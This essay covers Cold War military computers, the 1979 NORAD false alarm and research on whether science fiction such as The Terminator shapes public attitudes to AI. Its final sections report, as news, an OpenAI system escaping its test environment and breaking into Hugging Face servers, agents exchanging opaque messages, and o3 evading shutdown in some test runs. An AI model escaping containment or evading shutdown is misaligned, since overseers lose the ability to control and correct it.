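The largest of the early projects was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence system that went into full operation around 1961. Radar stations sent their readings to large direction centres, where computers "assisted human operators" (Volmar, 2019, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*). IBM built 56 of the computers at 30 million dollars each, and at the peak a fifth of its workforce depended on the project. Flood credits SAGE with some of the first modems and computer networks. Its military value was much smaller, because it tracked aircraft and the Soviet Union was by then building missiles.

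SAGE, like Skynet, is hard to attribute to a single maker. Professors proposed it, the Air Force paid for it and a company built it. On the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, Edwards traces its origins to academic scientists and engineers rather than to military demands, although military money and world events pushed it forward.

Operation Igloo White came closer to the fiction. From 1967 to 1972, the Air Force scattered sensors that looked like twigs, plants and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos to South Vietnam. The sensors picked up engine noise, body heat, movement and the smell of urine. When one reacted, a white shape that the operators called a "worm" appeared on a screen in Thailand. Computers calculated its direction and speed, guided jets to the right square of the map and could release the bombs, while the pilot might only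 watch. This usually took no more than five minutes, and most of the time no American saw the target.

Yet Igloo White failed in a way that hardly any film has used. Vietnamese fighters learned to set off the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks, so the jets bombed empty jungle. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A Senate subcommittee noted in 1971 that one year's claims far exceeded the number of trucks thought to be in all of North Vietnam. The operators never lost control of the system, but its data was false and they reported it as success.

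Edwards thinks fact and fiction supported each other. Real military computers made films such as *The Terminator* believable, and visions of automated war made the real projects seem coherent. In his first chapter, he supports this mainly by comparing the film with the events of 1984. Newspapers were reporting failures in NORAD's computers, President Reagan had proposed a missile shield in space, and a Pentagon research programme was funding tanks meant to find and attack targets on their own. The comparison is good evidence that audiences had reason to find Skynet believable, but weaker evidence about where Cameron got the idea. It does not show that any film changed a defence budget.

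### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, at the Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

People usually blame the alarm on somebody loading the wrong tape. In UPI's (2019) version, a lieutenant colonel accidentally fed a war-games tape into the missile-warning system. Flood's version is more dramatic: the country is four minutes from nuclear war and its defences are in "retaliation mode" until officers find a training tape on one of the drives.

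According to the documents, NORAD was running test software on its own warning computers, and part of a simulated attack passed from the test into the live display. The National Security Archive calls the story of the wrong tape a distortion. A diplomatic cable from the time mentioned a test tape but attributed the failure to a mistaken transmission, not an operator. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the incident, according to GAO, it got a separate test centre for 16 million dollars.

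The most detailed account of the response is a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, forwarded by the White House military assistant, Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the warning made no sense, because the satellites that watch for launches were working normally and had seen none, and the radars had detected nothing. A conference of senior officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

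Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from waking the President when he learned by telephone that the attack was not real. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and others have since questioned it.

Two more alarms followed in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The Senate then sent two of its members to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described how officers were supposed to assess a warning. Duty officers at four command posts first held a conference to compare what they could see, which they did 3,703 times for routine reasons between January 1979 and June 1980. If the threat looked possible, more senior people joined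 them, which happened four times. A third kind of conference would bring in the President, but nobody had ever called one. The senators concluded that the country depended on its computers, but "we are not controlled by them".

Brown and the senators had reasons to be reassuring. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also argued that officials would rather blame a chip or a clumsy officer than the system's design. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

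### What the writers borrowed and what they added

The Air Force Historical Foundation claims that the 1979 alarm inspired *WarGames*. It offers no evidence and wrongly dates the film to 1980, but the resemblance is obvious, since in both a simulated attack appears on the live screens at Cheyenne Mountain. *Colossus* came out nine years before the alarm, so the alarm cannot have inspired it.

All these writers could take a good deal from real systems. The military had computers inside a mountain, contractors who built them, and plans that left a president only minutes to decide. It was also under pressure to automate. According to Edwards, the speed and scale of nuclear war left so little room for human decisions that the armed forces came to rely on plans prepared in advance.

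The stories differ most from real events in who decides to launch an attack. In November 1979, NORAD's computers could display an attack but could not launch one, and the people watching the screens caught the false alarm by checking other instruments. In the stories about Skynet, Colossus and the computer in *WarGames*, a government has removed those people. This is a modest invention, because it continues a trend that worried real officials.

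Nothing in the record of SAGE, Igloo White or NORAD resembles a computer that forms its own purposes or bears a grudge. The real failures came from bad data, a cheap component and an enemy that used tape recordings to fool sensors. Writers took the machine's rebellion from a much older tradition of stories about artificial servants that turn on their masters, and gave it a military setting.

Making the machine a military computer helps a writer explain how it gets the means to destroy humanity. Rossum's robots have the weapons for their uprising only after governments have been buying robots for years, and HAL, which controls only a spaceship, can kill no more than its crew. A missile-defence computer has the bombs from the start, and secrecy explains why nobody outside the project objected. Cameron has often said that *The Terminator* began with a fever dream about a metal skeleton coming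 out of a fire. He needed a backstory to explain the skeleton, and the defence computer gave him one short enough for Reese to tell Sarah while they hide in a parked car.

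## Whether watching science fiction changes attitudes to AI

Audiences in 1984 had good reason to find Skynet believable, but nobody can directly test whether *The Terminator* changed what they expected of computers, because we can't observe the last forty years without the film. Researchers have instead asked people what they watch and what they think of AI, reminded them of films just before asking them a question, and in a few cases shown them a film. Most of the effects they found are small, several are indistinguishable from zero, and they point in different directions.

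### How a film could change a belief

Cultivation is the oldest of the proposed explanations. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed it in the 1970s to explain why people who watched a lot of television tended to overestimate how violent the world was. He argued that viewers slowly adopt the picture of the world that television repeats across its dramas, comedies and news, so no single programme matters much. If so, beliefs about AI should correlate with total hours of viewing, whatever people watch.

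Later researchers applied the idea to individual genres. Their version, genre-specific cultivation, predicts that people who watch a lot of science fiction will differ from people who spend as many hours on cookery programmes. How they differ depends on how the genre usually portrays AI, which is hard to say. If AI characters are villains only about half the time, as the newsletter Stat Significant estimated, regular viewers have seen plenty of likeable machines as well as murderous ones. The theory is consistent with these viewers becoming more worried about AI, less worried or staying much the same, so it does little to predict their attitudes.

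Narrative transportation concerns absorption in one story rather than years of viewing. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued that people absorbed in a story are less inclined to dispute it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and reports that more immersed viewers are more likely to form beliefs that agree with the story. One film that absorbs a viewer should therefore influence their beliefs more than a dozen they only half watched.

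Science fiction may change people's beliefs less than most fiction does. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments by Rapp and colleagues in which people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from ordinary stories. Perhaps a setting with time machines reminds people to keep what they learn from the story separate from what they know about the real world.

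Availability is the tendency to judge an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. A film can supply the example where no real event has. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), an article on the psychology of opinions about new technologies, argues that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely and how they weigh the possible risks. Through availability, a person who can picture Skynet's war in detail would take the ease of picturing it as a sign that it could happen. Researchers can easily test for this effect with priming, in which they ask one question that brings films to mind and see whether the answer to the next one changes.

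### The "killer robots" experiments

Critics of the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" accuse the coalition, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, of using science fiction to frighten people out of a sober debate. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the criticism makes sense only if the name does frighten people, and she tested whether it does. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans her questions. Half answered a question, in dry military language, about handing targeting decisions to weapons, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign for a ban, used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other.

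The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. The difference was within the margin of error, which is about six percentage points when comparing two groups of 500. The test therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. One reader suggested that a comic-book phrase might lead people to take the subject less seriously, and Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that too. Her conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to attract the press.

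In an experiment published in 2018 and summarised on Good Authority, a political-science website, Kevin Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films freshly in mind. Young and Carpenter also varied the label again. They assigned people to groups at random for only some of their comparisons.

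| Comparison | What decided the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons" | Chance | No effect on opposition |
| Film questions first or last, everyone | Chance | No significant effect |
| Many science-fiction films seen, or few | The viewers' own habits | Heavy viewers more opposed |
| Film questions first or last, heaviest viewers only | Chance, within a group that selected itself | More opposed when the films came first |

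If people formed their opinions from the examples that come to mind most easily (the availability heuristic), reminding them of killer-robot films should have hardened those opinions. It did not do so in the sample as a whole. When respondents gave reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. The worries they described were philosophical, moral and tactical. People can object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if they think a robot uprising is impossible.

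The results for the heaviest viewers are harder to interpret because these viewers chose their own films. But some of them were randomly assigned to get the reminder first, so the extra opposition in that group is some evidence that the films contribute to their opinions. This result comes from a small subgroup in one survey, where flukes are common, so it should be replicated.

Young and Carpenter concluded that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that reminding people of such fiction has no significant effect. The people who got no reminder had also grown up with *The Terminator*, or at least with references to it. If the film had shifted everybody's opinion in 1984, both halves of the sample would share the shift, and comparing them would not reveal it.

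Labels and reminders may also be too slight to change anyone's attitude. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, gave his respondents context for judging autonomous weapons. He reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when the description makes the weapons seem more necessary. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that if she had primed people with scenarios in which the weapons "turned on their masters", Horowitz would have been the first to complain.

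She has a point if the aim is to measure what the public already thinks. But a scenario in which weapons turn on their masters is much like a short story about dangerous AI with military origins. Giving it to a random half of the respondents would make the poll unfair, but it would be a fairly good way to test how such stories affect attitudes.

### What regular viewers think

Surveys can at least reflect years of viewing. In the Chapman Survey of American Fears of May 2015, 1,541 adults rated their fear of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. The average rating was 1.93 on a scale where 1 meant not afraid, 2 slightly afraid and 4 very afraid.

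People who watched more science fiction were a little more afraid. The correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After allowing for sex, age, education, income and employment, viewing accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in fear. The question about viewing also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so some of the frequent viewers may have seen very little about AI.

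Among the same people, fear of robots and AI had a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.36 with fear of drones. Some people seem to be more fearful in general, and this predicts their fear of AI far better than their taste in films does.

Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 and asked about their beliefs about AI rather than their fears. When asked to choose from a list what AI can do, 228 people (19%) chose "take over the world" and 624 (51%) chose replacing human jobs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to choose "take over the world". This counts against the simplest causal claim, that science fiction makes people believe AI can take over the world, although most people had several sources of information.

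Nader and colleagues report that people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) believed this, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who found them unrealistic. But if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Nader and colleagues report a far more statistically significant result, perhaps because their test also included people who had no opinion on realism.

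The gaps are larger for everyday dangers. People who found the portrayals realistic were less likely to say that AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance (45% against 59%). This looks like the effect the Royal Society worried about, in which implausible machines overshadow existing problems. The influence could equally run the other way, because someone who has never thought about surveillance has less reason to notice what the films leave out. The same people were also more optimistic about AI's future, which would be surprising if the films had frightened them.

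The most informative of these surveys is a panel, which questions the same people more than once. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing AI, paying for research with public money, and banning AI altogether. People with strong views on AI may choose films that match those views, but looking at who had changed their minds since March partly avoids this problem.

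Science-fiction viewing predicted neither support in March nor any change in support by the autumn. In March, the most frequent viewers scored about a tenth of a point higher than the least frequent, after adjusting for their other characteristics. This difference was too small to distinguish from chance and roughly half the gap between men and women. Total hours of television made no difference either, which counts against Gerbner's original version of cultivation theory.

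Brewer and colleagues also asked people what the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind. About one in ten named a fictional AI. Thirty-five people mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet, and 45 mentioned Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Those who thought of fiction first were no more opposed to AI than everyone else. Frequent viewers were no more likely than other people to name a danger, such as machines taking over, surveillance or lost jobs, but people who followed technology news were.

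Thinking of Skynet was not associated with opposing AI, which counts against the idea that films alarm people by putting Skynet at the front of their minds. But a word or two typed into a box is a crude measure of what a person has in mind, and support for AI is not the same as a judgement of how likely it is to cause a disaster.

Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. In the panel data, the predicted score among people who regularly followed technology news was 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched the genre. Among those who ignored such news, there was almost no difference. But fans who often talked about new technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65).

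Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which then presented AI as progress more often than as a menace, led fans to see the menacing machines as far-fetched. They also suggest that fans who talked about technology may have talked mostly about the frightening films, because those make better conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but Brewer and colleagues had predicted only the result for news and came up with the explanation about conversation afterwards. The effects are also smaller than the differences between extreme groups suggest. Accounting for all three combinations (science fiction with news, science fiction with conversation, and news with conversation) improved the prediction of people's attitudes by less than one percentage point.

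Both surveys from 2020 took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Many people can now compare the films with their own experience of AI, which could make fiction matter less or make some scenes seem more familiar.

More recent data bear on AI only indirectly. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered questions about two technologies that don't exist: uploading human minds to computers, and transforming other planets so that people can live on them. Regular viewers of science fiction were more in favour of both. For transforming planets, nearly all of this difference was associated with how immersed people said they felt while watching, as narrative transportation would predict. Some well-known stories about mind uploading are grim. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, an uploaded mind suffers repeated electrocution. Perhaps such warnings don't put viewers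 off the technology, or perhaps people who like new technology also like science fiction, however grim it is.

### Showing people a film

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the humanoid robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which contains no robots, three journalists investigate a man who claims to have invented a time machine.

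The students who watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost the same two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use or buy one. Their average willingness was 0.16 of a point higher, and with so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

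Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film promoted acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. They calculate that the film raised acceptance by 0.30 of a point through this path. However, the study randomized only which film each student saw. The later links in the path are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and a student who already liked robots may have answered every question favourably. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology could put some people off it, which would explain why the gain does not appear in the total effect.

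The experiment also gives no particular support to narrative transportation. The two films absorbed their audiences almost equally, and how absorbed a student felt did not alter the results. The experiment does show fairly well that a film can change what people imagine without detectably changing what they intend to do. The robot in this film is a friend, so the experiment did not test Skynet stories as warnings, though their defenders might be content with this result, since a warning could work through imagination alone.

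An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which Brewer and colleagues summarise, used pictures rather than films. Some people saw menacing AIs from fiction, such as Skynet and Ultron, the murderous robot in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), while others saw benign helper robots. They also received a message that presented AI either as progress or as a danger that could get out of hand. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the message about danger, and highest among those who got the helpers with the message about progress. The pictures seem to have had the most effect when the message agreed with them. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a still of Skynet above a newspaper article about AI risk could affect attitudes more than the film does on its own.

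Whole stories can change some opinions. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments in which dystopian fiction made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. They found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics or the feeling that one can influence it, which is the effect people usually expect. The experiments concerned politics rather than AI, but research on AI attitudes could also miss an effect by measuring only the expected one, as a researcher who had asked only about trust would have done here.

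### Why the results point both ways

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. The Chapman survey measured fear, Young and Carpenter measured opposition to a kind of weapon, Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI in general, and Appel and colleagues measured willingness to use a care robot. Without contradiction, one person could be slightly afraid of robots, oppose autonomous weapons, favour public money for AI research and want a robot to look after her in old age. None of these measures covers both parts of risk perception, likelihood and severity. Even the item about taking over the world was about what AI can do rather than what it probably will do.

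The films also portray AI less uniformly than their critics assume. When Nader and colleagues asked how the *Terminator* series portrays AI, 35% of those who answered said negatively, 16% positively and 40% a mixture of both. The positive and mixed answers make sense because the hero's bodyguard is usually a Terminator from the second film onwards. A fan who has watched ten hours of the series has seen one machine try to exterminate humanity and another sacrifice itself for a boy, and her viewing hours don't show which portrayal influenced her more.

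Self-selection can bias survey results in either direction, because both technology enthusiasts and people worried about technology may seek out films about robots. If the two groups balance, a survey will find no effect even if the films affect each group. People who avoid science fiction are a poor comparison group, because they still hear it quoted by people around them.

On balance, these studies give little support to the claim that watching more science fiction makes the public as a whole more hostile to AI. Effects on dedicated fans, on what people can picture, and on how people respond to news that resembles a film they know are more plausible. The studies cannot show how much the best-known stories have shaped opinions that nearly everyone now shares.

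None of these studies isolates the effect of where a fictional AI comes from. The surveys counted films, hours or sources of information, but did not record who built the machines. In *Robot and Frank*, the robot's maker hardly matters. The menacing pictures included both Skynet, a military computer, and Ultron, which the superhero inventor Tony Stark creates in his laboratory.

An experiment on whether an AI's fictional origin affects viewers' attitudes would have to change who made the AI and keep the rest of the story the same. *The Terminator* would suit it well, because Reese explains where Skynet came from in one short speech. An experimenter could re-record those lines for some viewers so that a toy company or a telephone network built Skynet. She could then ask all the viewers who they expect to build a dangerous AI, how likely they think it is, and how bad it would be.

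## How people use films to picture the future of AI

The students who watched *Robot and Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, but their desire to own one did not measurably increase. Similarly, many people can describe a war against machines in the distant future, but few of them expect it to happen. Interviews reveal this better than surveys because an interviewer can ask someone who mentions *The Matrix* whether she expects such a war.

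### The Budapest interviews

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, report on interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. Thirty were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. Vicsek and Pinter excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

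The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, without asking how likely either was. They asked what the student expected in a separate part of the interview, a distinction few surveys make.

Students easily imagined bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world in which people have nothing useful left to do. For many, the first image was from *The Terminator*. One young man described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know.

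Fifty of the 60 people mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. The seven could still be right, because a person can call a strict office "Orwellian" without getting any of her opinions from Orwell.

Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought that the films exaggerated something true, and they considered the full disaster improbable. If they thought it could happen at all, they typically put it 100 to 200 years away, although the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100. Vicsek and Pinter worry that such a remote date lets people accept that machines may take over one day without feeling any need to act, because research on psychological distance suggests that far-off threats motivate people less. They did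 not test whether it made these students less willing to act.

Some students who hadn't seen Terminator still knew the idea of machines taking over. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who never watched science fiction, knew the idea from other people and internet jokes.

A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so negative that they became more favourable to it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The two researchers suggest that people may also dismiss real concerns because they resemble a film plot.

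Many students interviewed before ChatGPT's release had no experience of advanced AI, and several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. Science fiction was therefore often their main source of ideas about AI. Many in the second group, interviewed after the release, had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some of them thought that a fluent chatbot made the films more plausible, while others thought that it showed how much the films exaggerate. The assumption that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future was common in the first group but had largely disappeared in the second.

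Different students took part in each period, so the comparison cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that the sample was small and not representative. Young, educated people may fear AI less than their elders do, and they have probably seen more dystopias. The wording may also have mattered. Asking interviewees for "a very negative future" with robots in it comes close to asking for a film plot, so the 50 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often people think of science fiction in ordinary life.

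### Why the good futures were vague

Most of the students had much less to say about good futures. They mentioned better health care and education, or robots that would cook and wash the dishes. The most common theme was an easier life, and many of the futures they described were little different from the present. Hardly anyone named a hopeful work of science fiction. The few titles that came up were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, although in *Elysium* only the rich have access to the miraculous medicine.

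Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter compared these claims with how much each student had described, and suspect some wishful thinking. One man said he found the good future easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

They attribute the gap to a shortage of stories, because films have given people ready-made plots for disaster and almost none for success. This is plausible, but the interviews cannot exclude the simpler explanation that disaster is easier to make into a story. A war provides sides, battles and an outcome, while general contentment has no plot. One student similarly said that a vision in which everyone is satisfied offers less potential for drama. If so, screenwriters and students would both find disaster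 easier for the same reason, and the films need not have caused the gap.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the interviews in Japan, where, according to the Royal Society, fiction more often presents machines as friends or tools. If Japanese students described good futures in as much detail as bad ones, the shortage of stories would be the better explanation.

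Vicsek and Pinter propose a remedy called backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They think people who can describe only the futures they fear will struggle to debate what they want. This limitation may therefore do harm even among people who don't believe the films.

### Fiction as shorthand

About a third of the Budapest students gave a film title instead of a description. When asked to describe a bad future, one said, "Like the Matrix!" This saves effort because the speaker can assume the interviewer knows the story.

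Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, had already described this use of fiction as shorthand. They held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, cloning and stem cells, and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules), but not AI. Participants named more than 40 books and films, and "Frankenstein" came up in about half the groups. They used the name to mean an arrogant scientist, or to express the feeling that someone had crossed a natural boundary, and seldom to refer to the plot.

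People could also mention Frankenstein to describe a fear they thought silly. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. It would be wrong to count her remark as evidence that she was afraid.

Of the three technologies Hughes and Kitzinger's groups discussed, nanotechnology worried people least, although many knew it only from *Star Trek* and similar stories. GM crops worried them most, but when asked for fiction about GM crops, the groups could offer little beyond *The Day of the Triffids* and "Jack and the Beanstalk". People distrusted GM crops because companies such as Monsanto were behind them, because the crops seemed an American imposition, and because they felt that nobody had consulted them. Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, and GM crops may have worried people more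 because they are food, but the comparison does count against the idea that the technologies with the most frightening films cause the most fear.

When participants did take a fictional danger seriously, they usually cited real examples to support it, such as the thalidomide scandal, the atomic bomb or the invasion of Iraq. The only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology was made up of Muslim women. They recalled science-fiction machines that could identify people on sight, and feared such devices because of the suspicion they had faced as Muslims since the attacks of September 2001.

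Only one of the 20 groups took its idea of a technology entirely from films. Its members thought a human clone would think and blink in unison with the original, and they were unsure whether a film about a cloned boy was a true story. They had never heard of stem cell research, so they had little else to draw on. To a lesser degree, the first group of Budapest students also lacked other sources for their ideas about AI, and they relied more on films than the students who had used a chatbot.

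People also drew hopes from fiction, and believed them more readily than the fears. Several participants remembered that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and took this as a sign that other inventions might follow. Most participants presented themselves as intelligent viewers who could tell fact from fiction. Hughes and Kitzinger caution that when people say films don't influence them, they may be partly trying to look sensible. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research in English up to 2025, concludes that the effect of the genre depends heavily on context.

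### What people called AI before chatbots

The best British record of how people described AI before chatbots is *Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal. They surveyed 1,078 people, weighted to represent the United Kingdom, and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 answers, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. In 7.7% of answers, people expressed anxiety instead of explaining anything, and 36 answers were little more than "scary" or "creepy".

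Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 what AI first brought to mind, about one in ten named a fictional AI. In Budapest, five students in six brought up science fiction. The countries and dates differ, and a student has more chances to mention a film in a long interview than in one written answer. Still, the task is probably the reason for much of the difference, because people need a definition to describe AI to a friend but a story to imagine its worst future.

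Films may have influenced the 25% who mentioned robots, even though they named no films. Cave and colleagues think people confuse AI with robots partly because films so often give AI a body, but they did not ask respondents where they got the idea.

They also showed people eight short statements about what AI might do. Two match parts of Skynet's story, and a third is useful for comparison. People rated their concern and the likelihood on ten-point scales, and the table includes only those who chose one of the three points at the relevant end.

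| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen "our military power" with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |

In this survey too, more people had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans than had heard of smarter weapons, but more people expected the weapons. People could have heard of either idea in the news or in conversation, so the figures do not measure the influence of films. They also do not measure how many people expected both things together, as happens in *The Terminator*, because someone could think smart weapons almost certain but find the idea that they would rebel absurd.

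### "Skynet Day"

Journalists use films much as the students did. In July 2026, a system made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. People online began calling 22 July "Skynet Day". In an Associated Press article, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast, but that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

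The other films they mentioned show that they were thinking of the escape. They recalled the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door, and the alien queen in *Aliens* working out how to use a lift. Like OpenAI's system, these creatures are dangerous and get past a barrier that people had trusted, though neither is an AI. As a story about escape, *Jurassic Park* is a better match than Skynet's story, which begins with nobody trying to keep Skynet in.

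Later in the article, Kellman and Bahr compared *The Terminator* with two Israeli military systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts check the suggestions independently. They also quoted Paul Selva, an American general who in 2016 spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", his name for technology that could make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. These comparisons keep Skynet's military purpose and its means of killing but leave out its rebellion, since nobody in the article suggests that Lavender disobeyed its operators.

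People used the same film to describe a company's system that escaped but had no weapons and an army's system that helped choose targets but followed its instructions. Skynet is a military system that escapes human control, whereas each real system had only one of those features. A reader who remembers only the word "Skynet" could easily think that the company's system was armed and that the army's system had escaped.

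Editors elsewhere made this more likely. Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* (2026) is a shortened version that omits the passage calling Skynet a military network, so readers new to the films would learn that it causes a nuclear apocalypse but not whom it was meant to serve. The headline in the Chinese-language World Journal, *人工智慧若武器化 電影魔鬼終結者「審判日」恐成真*, means roughly "If AI is weaponised, the film *Terminator*'s 'Judgment Day' may come true", although the article opens with the incident at Hugging Face, which involved no weapon.

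People could use the Skynet label without believing OpenAI's account. HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* (2026), a Romanian article whose title translates as "Has 'Skynet Day' come without our noticing?", also reported that some computing and security specialists were suspicious of that account.

NDTV's *The Skynet Question* uses separate examples for military AI and AI rebellion. It describes an American programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, but does not report any of them resisting humans. Its example of rebellion is a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3, which is not a military model, evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

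### Two films for two worries

A speaker's choice of film can show what worries them. In a September 2026 radio discussion, NPR's *Cineplexity*, two journalists explained which films the news had brought to mind. Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science, chose *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* because their machines have consequences that their makers did not intend. He had recently rewatched the end of *Ex Machina* and was struck that the viewer never knows what Ava is thinking. He got the same feeling from the strange messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another.

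Brumfiel did mention Ava's maker, Nathan, and compared him to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. But he also said that the machines in the two films he discussed went wrong despite their creators' best intentions. That description fits HAL better than Ava, whom Nathan kept locked up. Brumfiel therefore used Ava as an example of an unpredictable machine while excusing the man who built her.

Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, also prefers HAL, because the real danger may be an AI that doesn't understand people rather than one that turns against them. Fair Observer's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* uses the play *R.U.R.* to raise the question of motive, which doesn't require believing the plot. Rossum's robots rebelled because they were servants, and the article asks what reason an AI would have. It looks for an answer in Darwin, whose theory explains how living things can behave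 as if they had purposes without consciously wanting anything.

The other NPR journalist, Scott Detrow, chose *The Terminator*. He was thinking of the war in Ukraine, where AI is taking over more of the drone flying. He did not think AI was anywhere near seizing nuclear missiles, and Brumfiel doubted the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario "just yet". Like most of the students in Budapest, both men could use a film to picture the future of AI without expecting its plot to come true.

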